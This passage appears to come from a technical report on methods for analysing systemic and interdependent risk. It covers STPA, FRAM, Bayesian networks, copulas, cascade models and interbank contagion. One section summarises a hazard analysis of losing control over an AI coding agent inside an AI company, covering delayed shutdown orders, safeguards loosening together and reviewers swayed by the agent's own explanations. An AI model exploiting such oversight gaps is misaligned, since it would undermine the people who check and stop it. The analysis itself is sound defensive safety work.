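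FRAM is most useful when there is no event to put at the bottom of the fault tree. The guard's check may have become a little shorter each year as passenger numbers rose, without failing on any particular day. STPA also considers gradual change. The STPA chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's book on the STAMP approach, has a section on how controls degrade over time.

Neither STPA nor FRAM replaces fault tree calculations. A hospital deciding whether a third generator is worth the money needs failure rates and minimal cut sets, which a list of unsafe commands doesn't provide.

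### Evidence from comparisons

Leveson and Thomas say that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, and that in all of them STPA found every scenario the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They also say that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. A blind test of this kind would be excellent evidence, but their handbook gives no counts or details. Leveson (2003) had earlier called an STPA analysis "more comprehensive and complete" than the corresponding fault tree analysis, but she invented STPA, so this is not an independent assessment.

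*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compares STPA with fault trees and with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works out the effects. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no earlier controlled experiment that compared STPA with either method. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of other aircraft. The pairings differed between groups, so that together the groups applied every method to every system. For each task, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to look for software safety requirements.

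| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the different types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes needed | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in the first row were statistically significant, as was the extra time STPA needed. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They rated STPA as significantly more applicable than FMEA, but its applicability ratings did not differ significantly from those of fault trees.

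The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody had a list of the true requirements, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number that each method produced by the total from all three. The averages add up to 100%, which suggests that the total counted a requirement twice if two methods found it. In that case, the figures show only each method's share of the output, and a group could improve its score by splitting one requirement into two. The figures also can't be used to check the handbook's claim that STPA finds everything the other methods find. The comparison is based on nine group reports, three for each method, by students with little or no experience of safety analysis. However, STPA's longer working time doesn't explain its lead, because it produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA and 45% more than fault trees.

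The experiment contradicts the handbook on how long the analysis takes, at least for beginners, though professionals may have a different experience. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) cites a study by Kawabe and Yanagisawa of how people interact with a four-wheel-drive system, in which STPA was much faster than the alternatives.

The evidence from industry is mostly favourable but less controlled. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a 2014 case study by Leveson, Thomas and others that compared STPA with ARP 4761, the aerospace industry's recommended process, on an aircraft's wheel brakes. ARP 4761 includes both fault trees and FMEA, but STPA identified hazards it had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. However, the developers of STPA were again judging their own method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier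 AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The defects they found suggested that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Nobody applied a different method to the same service, so the pilot can't show whether another method would have found the same defects.

Many companies use STPA to supplement other methods. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo uses STPA alongside fault trees and FMEA for its self-driving cars, and values it for finding hazards from non-obvious interactions between components. Waymo also developed its own method for analysing the software that decides how its cars behave.

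STPA can miss hazards too. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares it with DeepSTPA, an extension for systems that include machine learning. DeepSTPA also covers the development process and the detailed functions of the learned components. It identified hazards, causes and remedies that plain STPA missed, but it took longer and was more complicated. The extra findings came from including more control actions, so STPA's results depend heavily on how much of the system the analyst includes in the control structure.

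This evidence suggests that STPA will find some software and human hazards that a fault tree analysis would miss. It gives much weaker support to the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find. None of these comparisons included FRAM.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to machine-learning systems with narrow tasks in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). Mylius applied it to the risk that an AI agent leaks its developer's code, and concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues published a broader analysis that applies three methods to one system, a company that develops advanced AI and uses an AI agent to write its software.

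Carlucci and colleagues wanted to know how the company could lose control, which they define as no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes that AI makes to the company's internal systems in time to prevent serious harm. The company is a generic one they reconstructed from published safety frameworks, risk reports, laws and research. They assumed it already monitors the agent, restricts its permissions, and has people review its code.

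They decided against estimating probabilities because there is no accepted way to divide a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of how inclined AI systems are to misbehave are still immature. They also rejected fault trees because a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable trigger.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming described in a 2015 MIT dissertation, is a variant of STPA for systems that still exist mainly as descriptions. The analyst checks whether the description specifies who controls what, with which commands and what feedback. AI developers publish no single document of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources and turned it into a control structure with 21 rows. The check produced about 50 items on completeness and consistency.

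Many of the gaps were about responsibility. The public sources described monitoring and access controls in some detail, but gave much less detail about who sets and updates the policies behind them. Four control actions had no named owner, including pausing the use of a model and reporting incidents to the regulator. The sources named someone who could expand the use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in the public record, and that a real company may well have assigned the tasks without disclosing it. They propose that developers disclose the missing information or explain why it isn't needed.

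For the STPA, the researchers modelled three controllers: the safety oversight team, the software engineer and the agent itself. They listed eight hazards, including safeguards that don't match the model's abilities and an agent that works faster than the overseers can detect a problem and intervene. A language model then drafted about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general types.

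Delay was a recurring theme. The oversight team may correctly decide to stop the agent but wait so long for approval that the order comes too late, or the warning may reach the team late. As with the train door that opens too late in a fire, the command is right and only its timing makes it dangerous. Some of the eight hazards are rather close to causes by the handbook's standards. For example, "the AI system has more permissions than its task requires" describes one component, not the state of the whole company, and starting from it could narrow the search.

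The FRAM model has six functions. Four are daily activities, in which a developer works with the agent, the agent writes and runs code, the company integrates the code, and other staff and software monitor the agent. The remaining two provide the infrastructure and set the policies. Carlucci and colleagues kept four patterns in which ordinary variation could weaken control:

- Safeguards loosen together over months, because the same pressure for productivity affects the policies behind all of them.
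- The company switches to a new model overnight, while the monitoring is still calibrated for the old one.
- The agent's work gradually becomes part of the standard by which people and tests judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so their judgement is less independent than it appears.

Drift that affects several checks at once can greatly increase the chance that a problem gets past all of them. Suppose four independent checks each miss one problem in ten, so that together they miss one in 10,000. If the same pressure doubles each check's miss rate, together they miss 16 in 10,000. This is a sixteenfold increase for the system, though someone who inspects a single check will see only a doubling.

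Carlucci and colleagues also report discarding two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. These discards are useful to know about, because a company would learn little from a method that classed every pattern as a danger.

The methods complement each other to some extent. STECA showed that no named person was responsible for keeping the policies up to date, and the FRAM drift pattern describes what could happen as a result. Carlucci and colleagues recommend applying STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, although they ran the three in parallel. They conclude that testing the model alone would have produced none of the findings. That seems right, since the findings are about the company. But they did not compare the three methods with a fault tree or with an experienced auditor,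 who might also have noticed that nobody was in charge of pausing the model.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They had only public documents, which describe how people are supposed to work, whereas FRAM is designed for observing how they actually work. They have not confirmed that any of the hazards or patterns occurs in practice. All three methods depend on judgement, so other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same sources and find different hazards, which makes the results hard to validate. Their use of language models may have influenced which scenarios they considered.

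FRAM has two further problems when applied to AI. It assumes that technical functions vary little, which isn't true of an AI agent, so Carlucci and colleagues had to override this assumption. It also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. For example, a guard with too little time may overlook a trapped coat without meaning to trap anyone. FRAM would be the wrong tool for an agent that deliberately worked against the controls, because its behaviour would not be ordinary variation. None of the four patterns requires such an agent, so they could occur even with a model that has no hidden aims.

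Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies regularly report figures that would reveal drift, such as how much code the agent writes relative to its reviewers' capacity. The public would see summaries, and an auditor would receive the sensitive details in confidence. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank the hazards or estimate their probabilities, because they thought numbers based on public documents would give a false impression of precision. They leave the ranking to people inside a company, who can see its incident histories and review records.

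## Representing dependence between probabilities

STPA and FRAM can find unnoticed links, but neither quantifies how much a link matters. The beta factor quantifies this for similar components with one shared cause, but many links don't have that form. For example, a power cut makes a water failure more likely without making it certain, and an attacker who is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next.

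### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain variables. An arrow from A to B means that B depends directly on A, and A is called a parent of B. Judea Pearl developed the method in the 1980s. Pearl (1986) wanted a computational model of how people combine data from many sources into a coherent interpretation when most of what they know is uncertain and incomplete.

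The chain rule of probability splits any joint probability into factors, where the bar means "given":

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is always true, but the last factor depends on every other variable. A network adds the assumption that once you know a variable's parents, the variables before it in the list tell you nothing more about it. As the textbook chapter *Belief Networks* shows, the product then becomes

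P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The hospital's three suppliers form a network with arrows from power to water and from power to phones. The numbers for power and water come from the first section, and the 0.8 for phones is new.

| Variable | Parent | Chance of a long failure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power | None | 0.02 |
| Water | Power | 0.5 if the power fails, 0.01 if it doesn't |
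| Phones | Power | 0.8 if the power fails, 0.01 if it doesn't |

Power, water and phones all fail with probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008. Water and phones fail while the power stays on with probability 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001. The total probability that both water and phones fail is therefore about 0.0081. Water fails in 1.98% of years and phones in 2.58%, so an analyst who multiplied these two figures would get 0.0005, about sixteen times too low. The two failures are dependent because water and phones share a parent, power, even though no arrow joins them.

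Evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. Suppose the taps run dry and nobody knows why. By Bayes' rule,

P(power failed | water failed) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

Learning that the taps are dry raises the probability of a power failure from 2% to 51%. If the phones are also dead, it rises to 99%. Software does the same calculation for networks with hundreds of variables.

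The direction of an arrow matters for predicting the effects of an intervention. The same yearly records would fit a network with an arrow from water to power, and it would give the same 51%. But an analyst who believed that arrow would expect better pumps to prevent power failures. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) list among the method's drawbacks that the graph is a strong assumption and is hard to validate fully.

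New records can also change the numbers in the tables. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. Suppose the 0.5 for water is an expert's estimate, treated as if the water had failed in 5 out of 10 long power cuts. If records then show that it failed in 6 out of 30, the new estimate is (5 + 6) / (10 + 30) ≈ 0.28. Researchers already use Bayesian networks where there are few accidents to count, such as in studies of ship collisions and of chemical plants where damage to one unit can spread to the next.

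A fault tree is easy to convert into a Bayesian network. An AND gate becomes a conditional probability table in which the probability of failure is 1 when all the parents fail and 0 otherwise. The network also allows probabilities between 0 and 1, so it can represent a waterworks that survives half of all long power cuts.

### An attack in five steps

Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker completes five steps, and each step works half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03.

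Now suppose the attacker relies on an AI model for all five steps, and one hidden capability determines how well it does. Half the time the capability is strong, and each step works with probability 0.9. The other half it is weak, and each step works with probability 0.1. Each step still works half the time on average, but the attack succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

This is more than nine times the figure for independent steps. In a Bayesian network, the hidden capability would be a single parent with five arrows leading out of it.

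Someone who tests each step separately will find a 50% success rate every time and learn nothing about the hidden capability. Testing each attacker on two steps would reveal it, because both steps would succeed 41% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. A defender who sees an attacker complete the first step should also be much more worried than independence would imply, because the chance that the whole attack succeeds is then 59% rather than 6%.

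The same dependence can lower a risk. If any one of the five steps were enough on its own, the attacker would get in 97% of the time with independent steps but only 70% of the time with the hidden capability.

The meaning of "half the time" also matters. If attackers use many different AI models and half are strong, 1,000 attempts will produce about 295 successes. If they all use the same model and there is a 50% chance that it is strong, there will be either about 590 successes or almost none. The average is the same, but defenders would plan for the two cases differently.

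Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is useful for writing malware, for example, is probably also useful for hiding it.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The five-step attack is easy to calculate by hand because the hidden capability has only two values. When many inputs are uncertain, analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer draws a value for each input from its probability distribution, runs the model with those values and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times, and the results show how often each level of damage occurred.

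The simulation includes only the dependence that its programmer builds in. If the programmer draws 0.9 or 0.1 separately for each of the attack's five steps, the average chance of success is 0.03, the same as for independent steps. Drawing once per run and using that value for all five steps gives 0.30. Each step has the same distribution in both programs, so checking the inputs one at a time would not reveal the mistake.

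Rare events are another difficulty. Ten thousand simulated attacks will estimate the 0.30 to within about one percentage point, but ten thousand simulated years would probably not contain a single accident with a yearly probability of one in a million. For such events, analysts need far more runs, or a method that samples the dangerous cases more often and corrects for the oversampling.

Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, partly because they think simulation typically needs historical data. They seem to overstate the difference. As Touzet and colleagues point out, experts can supply the distributions for a simulation too, and simulation is one way to compute a network's results.

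Touzet and colleagues also want high-stakes assessments to separate ignorance from chance variation. They use a scale from Paté-Cornell whose second-highest level is a single curve of probability against damage, like Kaplan and Garrick's. The highest level is a family of such curves, whose spread shows how unsure the analysts are. If all attackers use one AI model of unknown strength, the family would have two very different curves, and a single averaged curve would hide the difference.

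### Copulas

An analyst may know that two quantities tend to rise together without knowing why. A copula is a function that joins their separate distributions into a joint one, without any claim about causes. If F₁(x) is the probability that X is at most x, and F₂(y) is the probability that Y is at most y, then

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

where C is the copula. For independent quantities, C(u, v) = u × v. For quantities that always rise and fall in step, C(u, v) = min(u, v), which is Fréchet's upper limit. Every other copula also lies between Fréchet's two limits. The practical advantage is that the analyst can try out different kinds of dependence without touching the separate distributions.

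Choosing a copula is harder, because different copulas can have the same correlation. Suppose a power company and a water company each know how much their repair bills vary from year to year, and their rankings of the years from cheapest to most expensive have a correlation of 0.5. A Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from a pair of correlated bell curves, implies that both bills will be in their worst 1% about once in 700 years. If instead the weather pushes both bills to the same rank in half of all years, and the bills are unrelated in the other half, the correlation is still 0.5, but both bills will be in their worst 1% about once in 200 years. Few companies have records long enough to show how often their worst years coincide.

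### Measuring the combined loss

People usually want to reduce a joint distribution of losses to a single number. A common choice in finance is value-at-risk, which at the 95% level is the smallest amount that losses exceed no more than 5% of the time.

Suppose a firm owns two factories. Each has a 4% chance per year of a fire that costs £100 million, and the fires are independent. Each factory's value-at-risk is zero, because it has no loss in 96% of years. But the chance of at least one fire is 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%, so the firm's value-at-risk is £100 million.

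Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Value-at-risk lacks the one known as subadditivity:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

Here ρ is the measure of risk, and X and Y are two losses. The risk of the combination should never exceed the sum of the separate risks. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, satisfies this condition. It is £80 million for each factory and about £103 million for the firm, below the sum of £160 million.

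With a subadditive risk measure, the sum of the parts' separate risk figures is an upper limit for the whole system, whatever the dependence between the parts. If both factories always burned down together, the firm's expected shortfall would equal that limit, £160 million. An analyst who doesn't know the dependence can still rely on the limit, provided that the total loss is the sum of the separate losses. The hospital doesn't meet this condition, because it loses 1,000 operations when power and water are both out, rather than the 150 (100 + 50) that adding the separate losses would give. If a model leaves out that interaction, no risk measure can correct for the omission.

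*Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, used theory and simulations to study possible violations, and found that value-at-risk is subadditive in most practical applications. It concluded that there was no reason to adopt a more complicated measure for the sake of coherence alone. That may well be right for ordinary portfolios. But rare disasters often look like the factory fires, with no loss in most years and an enormous one in a few, so the counterexample matters more for them.

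### The price of including dependence

Modellers have to quantify each dependence they include. A model with *n* parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, which is 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. If experts guess the correlations one at a time, their guesses may also contradict each other. For example, if the correlation between A and B is 0.9, and so is the correlation between B and C, then A and C cannot be uncorrelated.

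The main difficulty with Bayesian networks comes from variables with many parents. *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) notes that a yes-or-no variable with four yes-or-no parents needs a probability for each of the 16 combinations of the parents' values. With ten parents it needs 1,024, which is more than any expert can estimate carefully.

The network still needs far fewer numbers than a full joint distribution, entirely because the analyst leaves out some of the arrows. According to *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, a full joint distribution over *n* yes-or-no variables takes on the order of 2ⁿ numbers, while a network in which no variable has more than *k* parents takes on the order of n × 2ᵏ. For 30 variables with at most three parents each, that is about 240 numbers instead of about a billion.

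Analysts can sometimes shrink the tables. The hospital's batteries matter only when the grid is down, so the table doesn't need separate entries for good and bad batteries while the grid is up. If each cause acts on its own, the analyst can estimate one probability per cause and combine them with the formula for an OR gate, so about ten numbers are enough for ten parents. But this is another independence assumption, and it wouldn't suit the hospital's power and water.

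A standard network also cannot contain a feedback loop. The loop between the grid and the phones would need arrows in both directions, and the product formula then fails. In the extreme case where each of two variables copies the other, the products for all possible combinations add up to 2, but probabilities must add up to 1. The usual solution is to give each variable a separate node for each hour, so that the phones at noon affect the grid at one o'clock. This removes the loop, but a two-day outage with three variables then needs 144 nodes. Models designed for feedback often handle such loops better.

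### When a dependence is not worth adding

Jackson and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a dependence term may add parameters so uncertain that they defeat its purpose. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that the available data justify more complex models. The five-step attack shows when such doubts are justified. In each row below, every step works half the time on average, and only the gap between strong and weak changes.

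| Chance per step when strong / weak | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 (independent) | 0.03 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.50 |

If the truth is 0.6 / 0.4, an analyst who assumes independence is off by only about 0.01, while one who adds a dependence and guesses 0.8 / 0.2 is off by 0.12. If the truth is 0.9 / 0.1, assuming independence gives an error of 0.26, and guessing 0.8 / 0.2 halves it. A dependence is worth adding when it is probably strong, or when there is some evidence of its size. One shared cause with a single uncertain number is also much easier to defend than ten separate correlations.

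An analyst who doesn't know the gap between strong and weak can only say that the chance of success is between 0.03 and 0.50. This range is wider than a model with independent steps would give, but it isn't a worse estimate, because the narrower answer depends on an assumption that nobody has checked. The analyst can start by checking whether the decision is the same at 0.03 and at 0.50. If it is, they can leave the dependence out and say so. If it isn't, they need to measure the gap.

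Errors of this kind can also distort comparisons between safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reasonably points out that two models can disagree about the yearly damage and still agree on which measure works best, but they can also disagree on the best measure. Suppose the defenders can either halve the success rate of one step or make the strong capability half as common. With the hidden capability in the model, both options reduce the chance of a successful attack from 0.30 to 0.15. An analyst who sees only the averages would calculate 0.016 for halving one step and 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002 for limiting the capability, which lowers the average of every step to 0.3. Limiting the capability would seem to leave less than a sixth as much risk as halving one step, and the defenders might pay far too much for it.

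## Cascades and feedback between systems

In a Bayesian network, a disturbance cannot return to the variable where it started unless the analyst copies every variable for each time step. Cascade models include this feedback directly. They contain a rule for how damage in one system harms another, and a computer applies the rule repeatedly until the systems reach a fixed point, a state that the rule no longer changes. The shape of the rule largely determines whether a small shock stays small.

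### Losses that shrink with each round

In the simplest models, losses in one system are proportional to losses in another. The best-known example is the inoperability input-output model, which Haimes and Jiang introduced in 2001. It is based on the economist Wassily Leontief's model of how industries depend on each other's products. Santos (2006), in *Inoperability input‐output modeling of disruptions to interdependent economic systems*, describes inoperability as the percentage of a system's production that a disruption affects, relative to the desired level. The model is a single equation:

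q = A q + c

Here *q* lists each sector's total loss of function, *c* lists the losses that the initial shock causes directly, and *A* is a table of dependencies. The entry aᵢⱼ is the loss in sector *i* for each unit of loss in sector *j*.

Suppose a storm knocks out 10% of the power supply. Telecoms depend on power with a coefficient of 0.5, and power depends on telecoms with a coefficient of 0.3. Telecoms therefore lose 5%, which costs the power sector another 0.3 × 5% = 1.5%, which costs telecoms another 0.75%, and so on. Each trip round the loop adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 times as much as the one before, so the power sector's total loss is

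10% × (1 + 0.15 + 0.15² + …) = 10% / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 11.8%

Telecoms lose half of that, about 5.9%. For any number of sectors, the same sum is

q = (I − A)⁻¹ c

where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Assessing each system in isolation would give losses of 10% for power and 0 for telecoms. A one-way chain from power to telecoms would give 10% and 5%, which is close to the full model's result, so the feedback matters little in this case. It matters a great deal when the links are strong. If both coefficients were 0.9, the chain would give 10% and 9%, while the full model would give 53% and 47%.

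Indirect links can also outweigh direct ones. *Lecture5 Interdependent CIs* (2025), from a university course on critical infrastructure, includes a table of dependencies between three systems. System 3 depends directly on system 1 with a coefficient of 0.2. It also depends on system 2 with a coefficient of 0.6, and system 2 depends on system 1 with a coefficient of 0.4, so the indirect link adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, more than the direct one.

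*Modeling Interdependencies of Critical Infrastructures After Hurricane Sandy*, by Cimellaro, Crupi and colleagues, applies the inoperability input-output model to the New York area after the hurricane of October 2012. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, argue that the model is a straightforward application of standard input-output analysis, though a potentially very relevant one. Because the model comes from economics, its coefficients may be based on spending, and these could be far too low to reflect how much one system depends on another. For example, electricity may be a small part of a phone company's costs, but the company can do almost nothing without it.

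The basic model also does not represent time. Dynamic versions give each sector a recovery rate, which the lecture derives from how long the sector takes to eliminate 99% of its loss. If that takes *T* days, and nothing else disturbs the sector, the rate is ln(100)/*T* per day, and 10% of the loss remains after *T*/2 days. Real repairs may not follow this smooth curve, especially if a shortage of one part delays all of them.

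A more serious limit is that doubling the shock always doubles the losses. The model therefore has no tipping point, and it cannot represent a hospital that can cope with losing power or water, but not both. With coefficients of 1 and 0.95, it would even turn the storm's 10% into a loss of 200%. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) lets the coefficients change as each infrastructure moves between several states, and demonstrates this on linked power and water networks.

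### Gradual damage that ends in collapse

Some models have a tipping point even though every part follows a simple rule. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. *Nature* published the work in 2010, and it led to many further studies.

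The cascade begins when a random fraction of the power stations fails. The rest of the grid breaks into clusters, and only the stations in the largest cluster keep working. Every communication node that relied on a failed station then fails. Since the communication network has different connections, it breaks apart in different places, and the nodes cut off from its largest cluster also fail, which causes more power stations to fail. This continues until neither network loses any more nodes.

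Let *p* be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, *k* the average number of connections per node, and *P* the fraction still working at the end. For very large networks with random connections,

one network alone: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

two interdependent networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression in brackets is the probability that a node has at least one connection to the working cluster. A node in an interdependent pair needs such a connection in both networks, which is why the expression is squared. With four connections per node, the formulas give these results:

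| Nodes that fail initially | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The pair collapses when the initial failure exceeds 1 − 2.4554/k, or about 38.6%. A single network doesn't fall apart until it has lost 1 − 1/k of its nodes, or 75%, and its largest cluster shrinks gradually to nothing before then. The first row is perhaps as worrying as the last, because someone who tested the pair only with small outages would conclude that the interdependence was almost harmless.

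Buldyrev and colleagues also found that interdependent networks with a few highly connected hubs were more vulnerable to random failures than more uniform ones with the same average number of connections. This reverses the familiar result for single networks, where hubs usually make the network more robust because most random failures miss them. In an interdependent pair, a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it.

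These results depend on strong assumptions. Every node relies on exactly one node in the other network, which relies on it in return. Connections are random, regardless of distance. A node outside the largest cluster fails completely, even if it has its own generator, and nobody repairs anything or intervenes. In networks of realistic size, the threshold is less sharp, because chance determines whether a pair of networks near the threshold survives.

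### Later work on interdependent networks

*Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) relaxed the first assumption by letting only some nodes depend on the other network. Below a critical level of dependence, the networks declined gradually instead of collapsing suddenly, though failures still cascaded back and forth. In one case, where every node in the second network depended on the first, the decline was gradual as long as fewer than about 21% of the nodes in the first depended on the second. Giving enough stations an independent means of control could therefore prevent a sudden collapse.

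Interdependent networks are even more vulnerable when geography limits their connections. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) replaces the random connections with square lattices, in which nodes connect only to their neighbours. Two coupled lattices collapsed abruptly at any level of dependence above zero. At full dependence, they collapsed after losing about 17% of their nodes, compared with 41% for a single lattice.

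All of these models treat a power grid as a pattern of connections. But when a line fails, its current shifts to parallel lines, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, therefore compared a model based only on connections with one that calculates these flows. They used data on the Polish grid, which has 2,383 nodes, added a communication network with similar connections, and varied the fraction of grid nodes coupled to it.

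| Model | What happens between the networks | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Connections only | A failed node loses its connections in both networks | More vulnerable |
| Ideal smart grid | Communication nodes have reliable batteries and help to control the grid | Less vulnerable |
| Non-ideal smart grid | As above, but communication nodes may fail where the grid has cut off customers | Less vulnerable |
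| Vulnerable smart grid | As above, but a communication failure also shuts down the power node at once | More vulnerable |

Coupling helped in the two middle cases because a control centre used the communication network to relieve overloaded lines. Every simulated minute, it collected measurements from the nodes it could reach and reduced supply and demand. The connections-only model includes the harm that a link can transmit but not this help. It also erred in the other direction, making the uncoupled Polish grid look much sturdier than the model with power flows did.

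Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, also conclude that a model of an interdependent power grid and communication network has to include power flows. Their control policy first identifies the failures that are unavoidable because nodes have become physically disconnected. It then redistributes the remaining power so that no line overloads and the connected communication nodes have enough power.

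The 2010 result is a correct theorem about a particular kind of network, but these findings show that an engineer can't use it to judge whether a given link is dangerous. Korkali and colleagues' conclusion also depends on assumptions, because in their model no control centre acts on false data or is taken over by an attacker. An analyst deciding whether to connect two systems has to model what passes between them, including commands.

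### Banks that owe each other money

In finance, contracts specify what passes between the parts, which makes the modelling easier. Eisenberg and Noe proposed the standard model in 2001. Each bank has some cash and other outside assets, and a table lists what every bank owes every other. If a bank can't pay in full, its creditors share whatever it has in proportion to what it owes them, and its owners get nothing. Each bank therefore pays

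payment = the smaller of (total debt) and (own assets + payments received)

The payments received depend on what the other banks can pay, so the solution is again a fixed point.

Suppose Bank A owes Bank B £100 million. Bank B owes £50 million to Bank A and £50 million to Bank C, which owes nothing. Apart from these debts, A has £55 million and B has £10 million, so both can pay. Then A loses £20 million on bad loans, which leaves it with £35 million. *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) describes the "fictitious default algorithm" that Eisenberg and Noe used to find the result:

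1. Assume that everyone pays in full. A has 35 + 50 = £85 million, less than the £100 million it owes, so it defaults.
2. Assume that only A defaults. B now has 10 + 85 = £95 million, so it defaults too.
3. Assume that both default. A's payment is 35 plus half of B's payment, and B's payment is 10 plus A's payment. The solution is £80 million for A and £90 million for B. There are no new defaults, so the algorithm stops.

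With *n* banks, it needs at most *n* rounds. B made no bad loans to the public, and an assessment of B alone would have found it solvent. Bank C doesn't deal with A, but it still receives £5 million less than B owes it.

More than one solution may exist. Two banks that have no assets and owe each other £100 million could both pay in full or both pay nothing, much like the gas and electricity companies whose contracts allowed a total blackout. The algorithm finds the solution with the largest payments. According to *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* (2025), this is the only solution under mild conditions, such as every bank having some outside assets. *Banks as Tanks* (2017) shows that firms end up with the same payments, without anyone calculating them in advance, if they all pay their debts as fast as they can, like connected tanks draining into each other.

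The model understates the damage a default does, because it spreads the loss through the network without increasing it. In the example, A's owners lose £5 million, B's owners lose £10 million and C loses £5 million, which adds up to the original £20 million. A real bankruptcy destroys further value through legal costs and delays. Gai and Kapadia's 2010 model goes to the other extreme and assumes that a bank in default pays nothing, in which case C would lose its entire £50 million. The difference between £5 million and £50 million comes entirely from the assumption about what happens after a default.

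Banks can also hurt each other even if they owe each other nothing. If several banks quickly sell the same bonds, the price falls and every other holder becomes poorer. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) covers both these fire sales and default contagion, because a table of debts doesn't include fire sales. The table may also be incomplete, and later models relax the original assumption that the analyst knows every debt. Central banks now use models inspired by Eisenberg and Noe's in their stress tests.

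### System dynamics and agent-based models

The models described so far mostly calculate where a cascade ends. Analysts can use system dynamics or agent-based models to follow how it unfolds, including delays and changes in behaviour.

A system dynamics model consists of stocks, such as the amount of grain in storage, and flows that fill or drain them. The analyst supplies the starting level of each stock and equations for how the flows depend on the stocks, including any delays. The model then calculates the level of every stock over time.

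The loop between the power grid and the phone network is a small example of feedback. A storm breaks some power lines, and the number still broken is the stock. Crews repair 10 lines an hour while the phones work and 5 an hour when they don't. The phone masts have batteries that last four hours. After that, the masts work only if no more than 20 lines are still broken.

| Lines broken | Outage if the phones always worked | Outage with the loop |
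|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 100 | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| 120 | 12 hours | 18 hours |

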